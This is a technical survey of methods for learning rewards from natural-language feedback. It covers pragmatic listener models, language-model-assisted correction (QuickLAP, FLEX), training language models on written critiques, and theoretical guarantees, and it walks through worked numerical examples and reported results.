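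Sumers and colleagues do not report which conversations they used for the grid search that set the sentiment scale, the assumed noise and the penalty for unmentioned features. If they used the recorded games, the replay scores for the literal and pragmatic learners are somewhat inflated. The live games are a better check because the teachers were new, and the pragmatic learner kept its lead in them. But the new teachers played the same game with the same kinds of objects, so the result does not show that the settings would work for another task.

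The experiments also provide little evidence about people who are joking, impatient or trying to get the robot to favor them over someone else in the house, because the shared bonus meant that every teacher gained from a better learner.

Finally, the game assigned the teachers a fixed reward function and displayed the value of every object, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. A robot's owner may have vague or inconsistent preferences, and may change them after seeing what the robot does. Sumers and colleagues also needed the assigned values to score the learners, since a normalized score requires knowing the best possible choice. If the teachers had used their own preferences, the researchers would have needed another measure of success, such as asking the teachers afterwards whether the robot had done what they wanted.

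## Choosing among later ways to learn from language

The 2021 learners interpreted remarks with handwritten rules or with a small network trained on a few hundred episodes. A designer building a similar learner today could instead model why people say what they say, use a large language model to interpret the remarks, or train the agent directly on the feedback without inferring a reward function. The choice depends largely on whether the designer can list the relevant features in advance.

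### Modeling the speaker's goal

The 2021 pragmatic learner was built to treat "pink circles" on its own as a recommendation. In 2022, Sumers and colleagues derived such inferences from the assumption that speakers choose the words that will earn the listener the most reward. Their example is a guide who tells tourists which mushrooms to pick.

The mushrooms come in three colors and three textures. Green adds 2 points, blue −2, spots 1 and stripes −1, while red and solid add nothing. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, and the guide sees the tourist's current patch but not the later ones. The guide can give an instruction, which names a mushroom to take, or a description, which states the value of one feature. The model gives each utterance a utility:

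U = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

The horizon H is the number of patches, including the current one, for which the guide expects the tourist to use the advice. The present reward is what a tourist who takes the words literally can expect to earn in this patch. The future reward is the average over all 84 possible patches.

Suppose the patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 here. Only a third of all patches contain that mushroom, and a literal listener picks at random in the others, so the average reward in future patches is 0.25. "Green is worth 2" doesn't help in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, so the tourist picks at random and earns −0.33 on average. In future patches, a tourist who takes green mushrooms whenever possible will average about 1.3. At H = 1, the instruction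 is better, with a reward of 1 compared with −0.33. At H = 4, the description is better, with an average reward of 0.88 compared with 0.44.

A pragmatic listener runs this model backwards. It considers many possible sets of reward weights w and several horizons, and works out how likely a guide with each combination would be to choose the utterance u in the current patch s:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w), summed over H

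An instruction suggests a short horizon, so the listener infers little more than that the recommended mushroom is the best one in the current patch. A description suggests a long horizon, so the listener can also draw conclusions about other patches. In one simulation, an instruction and a description both led the listener to the spotted red mushroom, but only the description led it to infer that spots are valuable in general.

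If the guide is thinking only of the current patch and the listener assumes a longer horizon, the listener will treat a local tip as general advice. In the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, such a listener did worse than one that took the words literally. A listener that infers the horizon avoids this mistake but draws more cautious conclusions.

Sumers and colleagues then tested the model on 119 people and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each of the 99 advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 utterances in total. Each tourist's itinerary showed whether zero, one or three unknown patches would follow the visible one. As the model predicted, participants preferred instructions when no unknown patch followed and descriptions when one or three did.

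After a single utterance, a literal listener earned an average future reward of .79, and the listener that inferred the horizon earned .94. A listener that knew the weights perfectly would earn 1.75. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned .83 and .91, so in this experiment a wrong assumption reduced the benefit of pragmatic reasoning but did not eliminate it. The advice also helped listeners that then learned by trial and error. Over 25 picks, a learner without advice fell 12.1 points short of the best possible choices, compared with 10.2 for the literal listener and 9.6 for the one that inferred the horizon.

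The model wrongly assumed that speakers care only about the listener's reward. Such a speaker should exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 instead of 1, to make the listener more likely to choose spotted mushrooms. But participants regularly chose the true description, even when a false one would have earned more. A listener that assumes honesty could therefore infer more from a description than this one did. Most of this listener's gain over the literal listener came from instructions.

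Participants picked their utterances from drop-down menus, so the listener never had to interpret free text. The menus also offered no praise or criticism, the kind of feedback that teachers in the 2021 game used most. The speaker model could replace the 2021 rules about what people leave unsaid, but a learner would still need a way to map typed words to features.

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues inferred preferences from typed messages. They assigned participants preferences on eight features, such as airline and price, and participants used these to ask for one of three flights. If someone asks for "the JetBlue flight" and it is expensive, the choice of flight suggests a preference for expensive flights, while the wording suggests a preference for JetBlue. The model gives both kinds of evidence equal weight. On new sets of three flights, its estimates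 picked the best one 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that used only the requested flight and 57.8% for one that used only the stated preference.

Most of the benefit therefore came from the wording. The requested flights mattered more as a conversation went on, because people kept mentioning the same few features while each new flight gave information about all eight. A version that always used the better of the two sources would have reached 62.9%, so recognizing what kind of remark a person has made would still help.

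### Letting a language model interpret the remark

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, gave the job of interpretation to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Their robots learn from people who correct a movement by hand and explain it aloud. They cite the 2021 paper as an example of learning from language without physical input. Like the 2021 learner, QuickLAP keeps one weight per feature and updates it with Gaussian formulas, and the parts correspond closely:

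| Purpose | 2021 literal learner | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|
| Which features the remark concerns | Target features f, from a rule for each form of feedback | A 0 or 1 for each feature |
| What the remark implies about them | Sentiment ζ, one number per utterance | A proposed change in each weight |
| How far to trust it | Noise variance σ², always 1/2 | A variance σ² for each feature, based on the language model's confidence |

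The language model proposes a separate change for each feature, so QuickLAP can handle a remark that contains two opposite opinions. The 2021 learner would have averaged them. Because the proposals are changes in weights, QuickLAP also needs no hand-tuned factor to convert tone of voice into points. Instead, the language model has to get the scale right, and Abi Nader and colleagues assume that its proposals are correct on average and that its confidence is meaningful.

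QuickLAP then combines the remark with the physical correction, one feature at a time:

new w = w + (σ²Δ + d)/(σ²/v + 1)

Here Δ is how much the correction changed the feature, and d is the weight change the language model proposes. The variance v limits how far the weight can move, and v is about 1 for features the remark concerns and about a millionth for all others.

Suppose a driver steers away from a traffic cone and says "Stay away from the cones." The swerve raises the feature for distance from cones by 0.5 but brings the car closer to a puddle, lowering the feature for distance from puddles by 0.3. The language model proposes raising the cone weight by 2. In the paper's illustrative setting, a confidence of 0.8 gives a σ² of about 0.06, and the weight rises by 1.9, almost entirely because of the words. A confidence of 0.2 gives a σ² of about 16, and the weight rises by only 0.6, close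 to the 0.5 that the swerve alone would produce. Learning from the swerve alone would also lower the puddle weight by 0.3, as if the driver wanted to be closer to puddles. QuickLAP leaves that weight almost unchanged because the remark wasn't about puddles.

QuickLAP is narrower than the 2021 learner in two ways. It does not become more certain about a weight as evidence accumulates, because v depends only on the latest remark. It also caps d at five times the size of Δ, so a remark about a feature that the correction left unchanged has no effect. A homeowner who says "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" without touching the robot would teach it nothing. Abi Nader and colleagues leave purely spoken feedback to future work.

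The QuickLAP paper measures the squared error between the learned and true reward weights in simulated driving, after rescaling both. With a cone and a puddle on the road, the error was .076 for QuickLAP and .594 for a learner that used only physical corrections. In a three-lane scene with other cars, the errors were .347 and .450. QuickLAP reduced the error by over 70%, the figure reported in the abstract, only in the two simplest of the four driving scenes. The reduction was 23% and 35% in the other two, and 56% in a simulated robot-arm task. Vague remarks also reduced the error, though less than precise ones. Averaged over the driving scenes, the error was .277 after "Be careful" and .167 after "Steer clear of the cone," compared with .514 for physical corrections alone.

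A variant that left the physical correction out of the formula did about as well in simulation. However, the language model's prompt still included how the correction had changed each feature. When the researchers removed that information too, the model could no longer identify what the vague remarks referred to.

The formula mattered more with real users. In a pilot study with 12 expert users of a robot arm, both versions had lower error than physical corrections alone. In a driving study with 15 non-experts, the full system had lower error than both the variant (p = .015) and physical corrections alone (p = .040), and participants ranked it above both. They found it easier to understand than physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Some said things like "move to the right lane," which matches none of the car's features, and one said "stay away"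 while steering toward the obstacle. In such cases the system can rely on whichever signal is clearer. As in the 2021 game, though, the researchers chose the preferences and showed participants the behavior to teach.

QuickLAP cannot learn about anything missing from its feature list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the robot's feature list. After a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. In simulated navigation tasks that required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 99% on a scale from the worst possible reward (0%) to the best (100%), while a method that could only add features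 scored 69%.

FLEX uses language only to infer which features matter, not how much they matter. Asking the robot to stay even further from the laptop doesn't change that feature's weight. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense to guess what the owner means, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for unusual ones. If an owner has sentimental reasons for keeping the robot away from one chair, the robot might avoid all the furniture.

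### Training on the feedback itself

Nobody can write down a short list of features that determines the quality of an essay or a mathematical proof, so researchers who train language models have used written feedback without estimating reward weights. In an early example, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had a model revise its summaries in response to human comments, selected the best revisions and trained the model to produce them. When they combined this method with a second model trained on people's comparisons, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones about half the time.

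Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, note that a model can improve its answer after reading a critique, but users want a good answer on the first try, before any critique exists. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both the first and revised answers mostly teaches the model to use critiques. On two of three kinds of logic puzzle, models trained this way did no better on first attempts than models trained without critiques.

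In their self-distillation method, the model answers a question, reads a critique and answers again. Training then makes the better second answers more likely in response to the original question alone. Each second answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that two of eight first answers and all eight second answers are correct. Each second answer then gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the average reward of the second answers, which is more usual, would give each a weight of 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

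Their other method, feedback modeling, trains the model both to earn reward and to predict the critique. Critiques of failed attempts contain detail that a reward of 0 lacks, and a model that can predict them can later critique its own drafts.

Both methods beat training on rewards alone in every test. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, the model solved 5.8% of problems before training and 37.3% after training on rewards alone. Self-distillation raised this to 80.2% and feedback modeling to 88.0%. The gains in competition mathematics were much smaller. On one benchmark, the model scored 52.6% with rewards alone, 54.8% with self-distillation and 56.7% with feedback modeling. The content of the critiques mattered, since self-distillation performed worse when Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct.

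These results do not show that a model can learn this much from what people say. The critiques came from a language model with about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the gain may come from information stored in the larger model. Both methods also need a numerical reward for each answer during training, which a household robot's owner never provides.

### What an explicit reward estimate adds

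A reward estimate made of feature weights is easy to inspect. If the 2021 learner has wrongly credited pink triangles for a teacher's praise, anyone can find that weight and correct it. Training a language model on feedback spreads the effects over billions of parameters, where such an error is harder to find. A model trained to predict critiques can write out what it expects a critic to object to. This is informative, but those considerations may not have produced the model's answer.

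Weights also carry over to any new situation that the listed features describe, and a different planning program can use them. For a model trained on feedback, transfer has to be tested case by case. Song and colleagues trained a model on story writing and tested it on a wider range of writing tasks, where training with self-distillation scored 6.71 out of 10 and training with rewards alone scored 5.92.

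Training on feedback gives up a readable estimate of the reward, but it can handle stories and proofs, for which there is no usable list of features. For one person's preferences about a robot or a car, explicit weights seem better, because a few remarks are enough to change them and the owner can see what changed. A designer who can't name the features could try using a language model to edit the list, as FLEX does, before giving up on a readable estimate.

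### Guarantees when nobody reveals the reward

People giving feedback at home rarely supply a score, so an agent there usually has to learn from words alone. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* that an agent can learn to act well this way under three assumptions. First, the agent considers a set of hypotheses about the task that includes the true one, and it knows what reward each hypothesis assigns to each action. Second, it can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a remark. Third, the feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits the remarks at least as well on average as any other.

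A robot can't learn a reward function from feedback that is unrelated to reward, such as an owner saying "Great job" whatever the robot does. The third assumption also fails if the learner systematically misreads feedback. For example, if it always takes a teacher's complaints as praise, false weights will fit the remarks better than the true ones, and more remarks of the same kind won't help.

How fast an agent can learn depends on what the feedback contains. Xu and colleagues consider a problem with L steps and S options at each step. If the agent learns only whether the whole solution is right, the difficulty grows like S^L. With 10 options and 5 steps, that is 100,000. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, the difficulty grows like S × L, or 50. If it also corrects that step, the difficulty grows like L, or 5. If it gives the full solution, one attempt is enough.

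The HELiX algorithm discards hypotheses that conflict with the feedback and tries the action that looks best under the most optimistic remaining one. Its total regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action, grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) over T attempts, ignoring slower-growing factors. The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks toward zero, but halving the bound on it takes 16 times as many attempts. HELiX stops exploring once the same action is best under all remaining hypotheses, so the guarantee doesn't extend to recovering the true reward function.

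The proof applies to an idealized algorithm that can search every hypothesis. In practice, Xu and colleagues had a language model propose a handful of hypotheses and score actions under each. This version beat ordinary prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper, but the guarantee applies to it only to the extent that the model's proposals and scores are reliable.

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) describes a system that tests its interpretation of a user's feedback before relying on it. If a user rejects a film with "I wanted something from the 90s," the system treats the decade as a possible requirement, recommends several films from the 1990s, and adopts the requirement only if no reply contradicts it. On a film recommendation task, the system met the user's requirements within 20 recommendations 73% of the time, compared with 42% for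 the best prompting method.

Their guarantee assumes that the user's requirements come from a finite list and that the system can reliably recognize a contradiction. The method suits hard requirements better than the trade-offs that reward weights represent. The system never revises a requirement it has adopted, whereas the 2021 learner could still lower a weight after the next complaint.
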